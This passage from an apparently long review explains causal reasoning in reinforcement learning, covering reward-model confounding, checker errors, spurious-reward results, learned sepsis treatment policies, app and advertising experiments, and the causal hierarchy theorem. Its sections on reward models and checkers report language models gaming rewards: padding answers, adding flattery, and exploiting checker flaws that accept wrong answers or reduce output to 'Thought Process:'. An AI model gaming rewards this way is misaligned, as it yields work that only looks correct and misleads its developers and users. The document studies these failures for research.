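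This credit is accurate only if the prediction model is accurate for combinations that the agent rarely tries. Changing one decision at a time also causes a version of the robots' problem. If two tools returned the same fact and the agent dropped both copies, keeping either would have prevented the failure, so the method assigns full blame to each decision to drop a copy.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to whole agents. In one set-up, a "Thinker" helps a "Solver" with a task. The Thinker's credit is the reward they earn together minus the reward the Solver earns alone. If they succeed 80% of the time together and the Solver succeeds 70% alone, the Thinker's credit averages 0.1.

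The Solver's solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker just wrote, so subtracting its result doesn't bias the Thinker's training, but it does make the credit for a single attempt noisy. With these figures, the Thinker gets a credit of 1 on 24% of attempts, $-1$ on 14% and 0 on the rest. A credit of 1 doesn't show that the Thinker's help was necessary that time, because the Solver might have succeeded on another solo attempt.

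Designers of software agents can often save a session and restart it from any step, which doctors can't do with patients. They could then try different actions from the same point and compare the average final scores, without a model of the environment. To detect a difference as small as the one between A and B at each of 50 steps, they would need about 22,000 continuations of a single session. Each comparison would estimate an average effect from the restart point on, and would be only as meaningful as the final score, which may come from a learned reward model.

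## Do the rewards used to train language models track the causes of good answers?

A learned reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they choose. They then adjust the score $r(x,y)$ of each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ until the scores fit those choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model:

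$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred to it. Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

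The language model chooses its own answers, so by Schulte and Poupart's argument, no hidden factor distorts what it learns about their scores. But the scores may still reward the wrong things.

### Confounding and gaming

Suppose that every recorded pair contains one right and one wrong answer, and that people always choose the right one. Suppose also that careful writers produce answers that are longer and more often right, so that the right answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model could then predict 80% of the choices from length alone, even though padding an answer would not affect which one people chose.

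Now suppose that people are in a hurry and simply choose the longer answer. Padding then really does win.

| How people choose | Longer answer wins in the records | An answer wins if padded at random to be longer |
|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 80% | 50% |
| the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, confounding makes the estimate of length's effect on people's preferences wrong. Causal methods can correct it, given suitable assumptions or data in which length varies independently of correctness. In the bottom row, the estimate is right, but the designers wanted correct answers. A language model that pads its answers in this case is gaming the reward, because the padding causes a high reward that the designers didn't mean to give. Causal methods can help remove the influence of length, but somebody must first decide that length shouldn't count.

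Confounding can also lead to reward gaming. A reward model fitted to the records in the top row may give long answers high scores. Once the language model trains on those scores, padding an answer does raise its reward, so a better estimate of what causes reward would only help the model learn to pad sooner.

### Accurate predictions, failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks. They generated preferences from a known true reward, fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, and trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

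| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved backwards, even past the mouth and behind the head. It gave an average score of 277 to the robot that fed worse and 124 to the one that fed better, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the algorithm that maximised it. In the reaching task, performance improved greatly when the researchers removed inputs, such as joint angles, that had no effect on the true reward.

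As with the robots in the windy mazes, testing under the original conditions can't reveal this fault, because it appears only when training leads the agent to behave in new ways.

### Who wrote the prompts?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out assumptions under which recorded choices reveal what people would prefer among other answers. One assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders, which can fail when people write their own prompts. Their example is medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do.

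Suppose that experts prefer the technical answer 90% of the time and lay users 20%. If experts write 80% of the questions about rare diseases, the technical answer wins $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=76\%$ of those comparisons. If experts are only 10% of all users, it would win 27% of comparisons judged by users picked at random. The 76% figure is right for the people who usually ask such questions, but it poorly predicts what a newly diagnosed patient wants. Recording who is an expert and estimating each group's preferences separately would solve this.

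Another assumption is that the data contain every relevant combination of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of weakening this assumption. They labelled answers by a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following ¾, then varied the correlation between the two in the training data. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on data where the two features conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on, which developers use to train reward models.

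In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main case study, one group of raters judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness, and each group mostly saw the kind of prompts it would write. When the two groups' prompts didn't overlap at all, every reward model tested predicted a group's preferences on the other group's prompts with less than 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. Mixing the prompts helped, and so did a model design that kept the features of an answer separate from the rater's aim. All the models were given each rater's aim, which developers usually don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that model design can only help so much, and that developers should control which prompts and answers people see, ideally by assigning them at random.

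### Telling a reward model what to ignore

Researchers have treated length as a confounder since at least *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which includes a causal diagram showing it as one. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer's score wouldn't change if only an irrelevant feature, such as its length, were different. They can't easily produce the same answer at half the length, so they use a weaker requirement, penalising a reward model if its scores are distributed differently for short and long answers.

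One version compares all answers, and another compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. In the example above, 80% of the longer answers are right but only 20% of the shorter ones, so the first version, unlike the second, would penalise a reward model that scored only correctness.

To test this on flattery, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. They trained a language model on each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With the standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The version that compared all answers cut this to 62.64%, and the other version cut it to 19.78%. This measure exaggerates the improvement, because a language model that used the phrase in a random 97%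 of its answers would include it in all 50 on only 22% of prompts.

Removing a feature's influence can also reduce accuracy. In a test on film reviews, the standard method classified about 74% correctly, and its average bias towards or against reviews that mentioned certain topics was 18 points. Comparing answers separately within the preferred and rejected groups reduced the bias to 6 points but lowered accuracy to 59%. Comparing all answers reduced the bias to 12 points and raised accuracy to 88%. On reviews of restaurants and shoes, comparing within the two groups was usually the most accurate method.

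Wang and colleagues' diagram includes an arrow directly from the irrelevant feature to people's choices, so it allows for labellers who really do favour long or flattering answers. In that case, the method follows the designers' instructions and overrides the labellers' preferences. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model names the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties, so that it learns to ignore irrelevant features without anyone having to list them.

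They compared their method, Crome, with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table shows accuracy on the RewardBench test for one 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
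| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also did better than the others on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change to the text, such as paraphrasing, but it trailed RRM on hard chat in three of six set-ups. The supporting theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that relevant features don't affect irrelevant ones, but making an answer clearer may well change its length. The reward model was used only to pick the best of several answers, which is less likely to expose its flaws than training a language model against it.

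Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47 in four cases, even though developers had trained such models to have no length bias. A correction left three of these about the same and raised the fourth from 0.37 to 0.44. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so a correlation alone doesn't prove bias. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead find the neurons whose activity correlates with features such as length and suppress them, editing fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons. The edited reward models had 2 and 7 billion parameters. On two tests, language models trained on preferences labelled by these models did about as well as those trained on labels from a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model.

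None of the four main studies here applies Bareinboim's methods. Tien and colleagues cite his group's work on imitation but don't use its graphical test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use potential outcomes, a statistical framework associated with Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Wang and colleagues take counterfactual invariance from a 2021 paper by Victor Veitch and others, and Srivastava and colleagues draw on Pearl's general theory. The four studies share vocabulary and some basic ideas with causal reinforcement learning, such as adjusting for a common cause. But none computes bounds for cases where the common cause is unrecorded, which is where Bareinboim's group has most to offer.

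### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code on tests. This removes the human labellers and their tastes, but checkers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such mistakes. They separate the reward the designer intends, $r^*$, from the reward the checker gives, $\tilde r$. If the checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random, then

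$$E[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Random mistakes in marking answers shrink the reward's advantage for right answers without reversing it, as long as the share of right answers marked wrong and the share of wrong answers marked right add up to less than 1. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a fifth of the advantage. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

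Mistakes that a model can trigger do far more harm. When a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In another experiment, the checker was a language model that tended to approve answers with a promising opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Both models had correctly learned what causes reward, so the remedy is to fix the checker. Causal analysis of the model's own experience would not be a substitute.

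Well-regarded checkers can accept wrong solutions. An automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat a mistake matters more than how common the mistake is.

### When random rewards raise scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can learn when a checker's verdicts are coin flips, even though the formula then gives right answers no advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, with several rewards.

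| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip | 21.4 |
| putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with correct rewards raised scores by 29.1 points, but training with random rewards raised them by 21.4, so making the rewards correct added only 7.7. If we compared only the scores before and after training, we would attribute all 29.1 points to correct rewards. The other 21.4 points are like the recoveries in the clinic that either treatment would have produced. Because the researchers chose the rewards themselves, the comparison between rewards is an ordinary experiment and needs no causal diagram.

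The result depends on the model and the test. Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen. The other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with any of these rewards, including random ones, raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

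That comparison could be confounded, since the model might use code on easier problems. So they forced every answer to begin with a sentence proposing Python, and accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the scores of most other models. This isn't conclusive either, because in their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points. When they withheld rewards from answers with code, rewarding the box no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500, so the habit of using code is only part of the explanation.

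Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, even though they push each answer up as often as down. The training algorithm limits how far one update can raise a word's probability, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 0.5 can then gain up to 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Shao and colleagues argue in their 2026 revision that this limit, known as clipping, favours what the model already tends to do. In training without clipping, scores rose or fell by chance.

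Others dispute this explanation, and some dispute the gains:

- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything. They find that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new test without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave consistent gains.
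- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. On a test without such signs, random rewards brought a small gain, on the same questions that improved with correct rewards. That may reflect better formatting.
- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers on such training, including this one, start from scores that are too low. A training method should at least beat what a better prompt achieves for free.

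Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved. Leaked questions explain why the gains are largest on old tests, but they don't explain the gains that Chen and colleagues report for other model families. The dispute affects much of the field, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control.

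## What has been found in medicine and advertising?

Hospitals and advertisers keep large records of what they did and what happened next, and both sometimes run randomised experiments to test the effects of the same actions. Comparing the records with the experiments shows how reliable the records are as evidence of those effects.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, but how much of each a patient needs is uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn the best doses from old records.

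The researchers took 17,083 admissions at a Boston hospital, divided each into four-hour steps, and sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, which made 25 possible actions. The reward, given at the end, was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers estimated from the records how patients moved between states, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. They built 500 versions, chose the one with the best cautious estimate of expected reward, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

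A form of inverse propensity weighting estimated this policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore discounting, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system would need prospective trials before anyone could rely on it.

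### Why "never treat" scored so well

Three of the system's creators had already co-written *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which explains why such estimates are hard to trust. The team learned similar policies from the records of 19,275 sepsis patients in the same database.

Since the only reward comes at the end, a patient's record counts only if the doctors followed the policy at every step. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 met this condition. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, while the average patient stayed for 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients' records.

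One of the weighted estimates ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others, including the doctors' own. The few patients who received neither treatment were mostly less ill, so they were more likely to survive. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had usually treated those patients aggressively, and they often died, so minimal treatment looked better even though doctors had almost never tried it on them.

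The AI Clinician's results contain the same warning sign. In most of its 500 versions, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment, as Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The low death rate among patients whose doses matched the advice is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats. Both graphs also showed the fewest deaths where the doses matched, because sicker patients get larger doses. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the AI Clinician recommended none 70% of the time, so they must have agreed on "none" at least 53% of the time. Vasopressor doses matched 58% of the time, so most matches were cases where the patient got no vasopressor, and those patients were probably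 less sick.

The advice also depends on how the analyst simplifies the records. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

Four-hour steps can even make cause and effect appear reversed. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the record may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. In their example, it recommended neither treatment during hours of dangerously low pressure. This was one patient from a different dataset, so it doesn't prove that the original system would do the same. But *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety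 of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, confirms that fixed time steps can produce fragile policies and that the usual tests on old records don't detect the flaw.

Confounding is only part of this trouble. The shortage of patients who match the policy is a separate problem, which a larger database would ease.

### Patients who stopped treatment

Doctors also treat some patients less as they get worse. If recovery seems impossible, doctors may shift their aim to comfort and withdraw the drugs. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) uses records that include the falling doses but not the decision behind them.

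The researchers compared two programs. The first learned to predict doctors' doses from patients' measurements and earlier doses. The second didn't use the earlier doses and learned partly from estimated rewards. The first did better on both standard measures, with a prediction error of 0.0098 against 0.0742 and an estimated value of 65.3 against 63.4. They then raised the patients' recorded lactate, a sign of severe illness for which guidelines advise more treatment. The first program cut treatment by up to about 15%, while the second increased it by about 10%.

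Ren and Liao blame comfort care, but their data didn't label it, so they couldn't exclude the patients who received it and check. The two programs also differ in several ways, and agreeing with guidelines doesn't prove that a program would save lives. The test does show that a program can score well on old records and still respond to worsening illness in the wrong direction.

For a learner that is rewarded for survival, the two hidden causes bias the estimated effect of treatment in opposite directions. The sickest patients get the most treatment, so severity makes treatment look harmful. Comfort care makes it look helpful, because patients often die soon after treatment stops. An analyst can't tell from the doses and deaths alone which bias is larger.

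### A rule for one drug

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower question of when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already on the standard vasopressor. Their program decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward includes short-term signs such as blood pressure as well as survival, which partly addresses the complaint that rewards come too late.

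The program learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the researchers tested its rule on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while doctors started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decision matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

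The researchers also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain this away, a figure called the E-value. For a common outcome such as death here, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted. Then

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46.$$

A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole result if patients who had it were 1.46 times as likely to get matching care and 1.46 times less likely to die. (The paper instead describes a factor that makes both matching care and death more likely, which would hide a benefit rather than create one.) By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The data don't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, and either could plausibly matter that much.

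Another check tested whether matching care also predicted dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It didn't, but severity wouldn't affect that either, so the check provides little evidence against confounding by severity. The main result also lost significance when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

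Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin did not show a benefit, although The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that tailoring the start of the drug to each patient might still show one. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a randomised comparison of lower and higher thresholds for adding vasopressin. This trial would test the general direction of the learned rule's advice, but not the rule itself.

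### Has a learned sepsis policy reached patients?

The AI Clinician has moved slowly towards use with patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in "shadow mode", in which the doctors on duty don't see its advice. The next step, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, is a 64-participant study of whether the system can run in real time in four intensive-care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. It accepts only patients who are to receive full treatment, which avoids the comfort-care problem. The registry entry lists the study as not yet enrolling, and a copy of the entry shows that Imperial last updated it in February 2023.

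A randomised trial, CLOVERS, has tested something close to the AI Clinician's average advice. It assigned 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to either more fluid or less fluid with earlier vasopressors. ReachMD reports that the two groups had similar outcomes among 702 patients analysed after six months. But CLOVERS didn't test the main claim made for the AI Clinician, that doses should vary from patient to patient.

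New analyses of old records still reach different conclusions. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) uses records in which some treatments are hidden to compare always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it. Lower values mean less organ failure. A standard method gives 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, which are too close to separate. After correction for hidden treatments, the values are 62.1 and 68.6, which clearly favor always giving fluid. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about what is missing from the records.

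New algorithms have the same problem. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluates its policy on records because the researchers can't try it on live patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) reports that estimates are still unstable for policies that differ from what doctors do. According to the review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

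### Apps that randomise their own prompts

Trial and error is much safer when the action is sending a text message. In a micro-randomised trial, an app randomly sends or withholds a prompt many times per person, and this randomisation rules out confounding.

Such a trial tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, with 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app chose at random whether to suggest some activity, then counted the person's steps over the next half hour. Suggestions to walk raised the count by 24%, or 59 steps. The effect of suggestions faded over the study.

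This shows that a prompt works, but not that an algorithm can learn to send better ones. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports a trial that tested whether one can. One group received tips whose timing and type a learning algorithm chose, another received tips chosen at random, and a third received only messages asking about their mood. Across all groups, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%. Without the other two groups, researchers might have credited the algorithm with improvements that would have happened anyway.

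The algorithm brought no overall advantage. People with mild depression improved more with it, but the researchers found this only in an analysis they hadn't planned. The group without tips answered more messages than the other two.

The REINFORCE trial had a more encouraging result. It randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to receive either texts tailored to them by a learning algorithm or no texts. Medication adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher among those who received the texts. But nobody received untailored texts, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm's learning and how much came from being reminded.

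### Purchases that would have happened anyway

Adverts reach people who were already likely to buy. Advertisers choose such people deliberately, platforms favour users who seem likely to respond, and people who spend more time online see more adverts and have more chances to shop. Suppose an advert for running shoes has these effects:

| Users | Share of all users | See the advert | Buy without it | Buy with it |
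|---|---|---|---|---|
| already looking for shoes | 10% | 80% | 5% | 5.5% |
| everyone else | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The advert raises purchases by a tenth in both groups, so ten out of every eleven purchases by people who see it would have happened without it. But 2.65% of the people who see it buy shoes, compared with 0.22% of those who don't, which makes the advert appear to multiply purchases by twelve.

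*Social Influence in Social Advertising* (2012) describes the usual experiment, in which the platform withholds the advert from a random control group. Some people in the other group won't see it either, for example because they don't log in, so the analyst compares the whole groups. In this example, 0.590% of the control group and 0.631% of the other group buy. Dividing the difference by the 17% of the other group who saw the advert shows that it raised their purchase rate by 0.24 percentage points. The calculation is the same as for the randomly prescribed pill.

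Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough*, used 663 large experiments at Facebook to check whether analysts could have measured the adverts' effects without a control group. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more than advertisers normally have. One method, matching, compared people who saw an advert with people who were about equally likely to see it but didn't. The other, double machine learning, used one model to predict who would see the advert and another to predict who would respond. The table gives the median increase that each approach attributed to the adverts.

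| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late steps, the better method's median was nearly five times the experimental one. This is rare direct evidence on the assumption of no unmeasured confounder, which failed badly here even though thousands of variables were recorded and a program rather than a person decided who saw what. As Schulte and Poupart argue, a program's inputs are knowable in principle, but the analysts didn't have all of them, and the program doesn't control whether a user logs in.

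The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes a similar conclusion from an earlier Facebook study. It also cites two comparisons from medicine in which observational studies mostly agreed with randomised trials, so records are more misleading in some settings than in others. But estimating the effect of one treatment is easier than evaluating a sepsis policy that makes a new decision every few hours.

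Gordon and his co-authors later proposed training a model on past experiments, with each experiment as one training example. The model predicts the effect of a new campaign from features of the campaign as a whole. This avoids adjusting for differences between users, but it still requires past experiments on campaigns similar to the new one.

### Rewarding the difference

An advertising system can learn to target the wrong customers, even from its own random choices, if its reward counts only purchases that follow an advert. Suppose it can show one advert to either a loyal customer or an undecided one. The loyal customer buys 30% of the time with or without the advert. The undecided one buys 4% of the time with it and 2% without it. A system rewarded for each purchase after an advert will choose the loyal customer, although the advert only affects the undecided one.

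Counting every purchase, including those by people who saw no advert, would fix this. So would rewarding the system for the measured difference. If it shows the advert with a known probability $e$, with $X=1$ when it does and $Y=1$ for a purchase, the reward

$$\tilde Y=Y\left(\frac{X}{e}-\frac{1-X}{1-e}\right)$$

equals the advert's effect on average. With a coin flip, a purchase after the advert counts as +2 and a purchase without it as −2. For the loyal customer these cancel out, and for the undecided one they average 0.02, the true gain.

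The same correction suits recommendations, since people often click on something they would have looked for anyway. But its results are noisy. In the shoe example, the system would need results from about 34,000 people already looking for shoes before the advert's effect on them was twice its standard error. It would also have to keep withholding the advert from some people who might have responded to it, which could lose sales.

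### Have Bareinboim's algorithms faced real decisions?

In the experiments by Bareinboim's group described in earlier sections, the algorithms faced simulated patients and casinos, games with part of the screen hidden, and simulated robots. The highway recordings came from real drivers, but the algorithm that learned to copy them never drove on a road. None of these experiments used an algorithm to choose a treatment, price or advert for a real person. Others may have tested the group's methods in the real world.

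Related work relies on similar tests. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* introduces eleven simulated test environments, including ones for dosage, pricing and targeting. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests a method that uses proxies for hidden causes on a sepsis simulator, after hiding whether the patient has diabetes in a quarter of cases. Simulators are very useful because researchers know the right answer. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that two standard methods overestimated how well a learned policy would do when diabetes and glucose were hidden in the same sepsis simulator. But researchers also choose what to hide, and they can't be sure that the same kinds of thing are missing from real records.

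Advertising would be a practical place for a real test, because platforms have both the records and the experiments to check them against. But the group's simplest bounds would be too wide to be much use there. In the shoe example, they would put the share of people who would buy if everyone saw the advert between 0.45% and 83%, while the true figure is 0.65%. To narrow that range, the platform would need an experiment or stronger assumptions about how it selects users.

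## Do capable agents need to be given a causal model?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the agent some causal knowledge, such as a diagram or a choice of which sensor to ignore. They disagree about whether a more capable agent would still need this help. Bareinboim and Pearl hold that data can't replace causal assumptions. Others have trained agents that learn causal strategies from experience, or have proved that an agent can't achieve some kinds of competence without learning a causal model.

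### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

In the monograph, Bareinboim and colleagues reject the idea that more data, memory and computation would eventually solve every decision problem. The formal basis for this is the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns Pearl's three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, start by defining what it would mean for a level to add nothing new. For a true model $M^*$, level $j$ collapses to a lower level $i$ if

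$$M\sim_i M^*\;\Rightarrow\; M\sim_j M^*\quad\text{for every model } M \text{ of the same variables},$$

where $\sim_i$ means that two models give the same answer to every question at level $i$. The theorem states that the models in which any level collapses have measure zero. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing one of them would be 0.

One of their examples shows how doing can differ when seeing doesn't. Half of all patients get a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The treatment may do nothing. But the same records could come from four equally common types of patient:

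| Type | Treated in the records? | Recovers untreated? | Recovers if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

Here, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. The records contain no evidence of this because the only patients who would benefit, type 2, never get the treatment.

The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces the same records but different effects. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also gives this result. The exceptions are in the step from doing to imagining. For example, if $X$ is a coin flip and $Y$ always copies $X$, then records and experiments together determine every counterfactual. Such models have measure zero, meaning that a random draw would never produce one, but they need not be rare in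 practice because engineers often build deterministic systems.

Causal inference is still possible with suitable assumptions, such as a causal diagram. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes the need for them as "no causes in, no causes out". Yang and Bareinboim add in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025) that the assumptions should be no stronger than the question requires, since stronger ones are harder to test.

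*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that neural networks can represent any structural causal model, but also that the hierarchy theorem still holds for them, so using a bigger network doesn't remove the limitation. A network trained on the records above could represent either the useless treatment or the useful one and fit the data equally well.

But the theorem leaves open who has to supply the missing knowledge, and in what form. Its corollary is that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. An agent's own trials provide knowledge at the level of doing, as Schulte and Poupart argue, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning the effects of actions from those trials.

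### Learning how to find out

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent could learn to reason causally without a built-in method for it. The researchers trained a neural network on many small puzzles, each with its own causal diagram of five variables, one of them hidden. The agent first gathered information, in some versions by watching the variables and in others by setting them itself. The researchers then forced one variable to a low value, and the agent picked a variable and received its value as a reward. To do well, the agent had to work out which variables the intervention would lower.

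The network learned this through ordinary reinforcement learning and could handle diagrams it hadn't seen in training. It also learned to choose informative interventions. Nobody gave it the diagrams, but the training puzzles all came from one family of simple models, and what it learned about that family partly replaced the assumptions a researcher would otherwise supply.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) went further in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*. Their agents trained only by imitating an expert, without acting themselves. The expert first experimented to see what affected what, then used the findings to reach a goal. When the agents were later allowed to act, they experimented too, and they found and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models could do something similar after reading a few examples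 of experiments with explanations.

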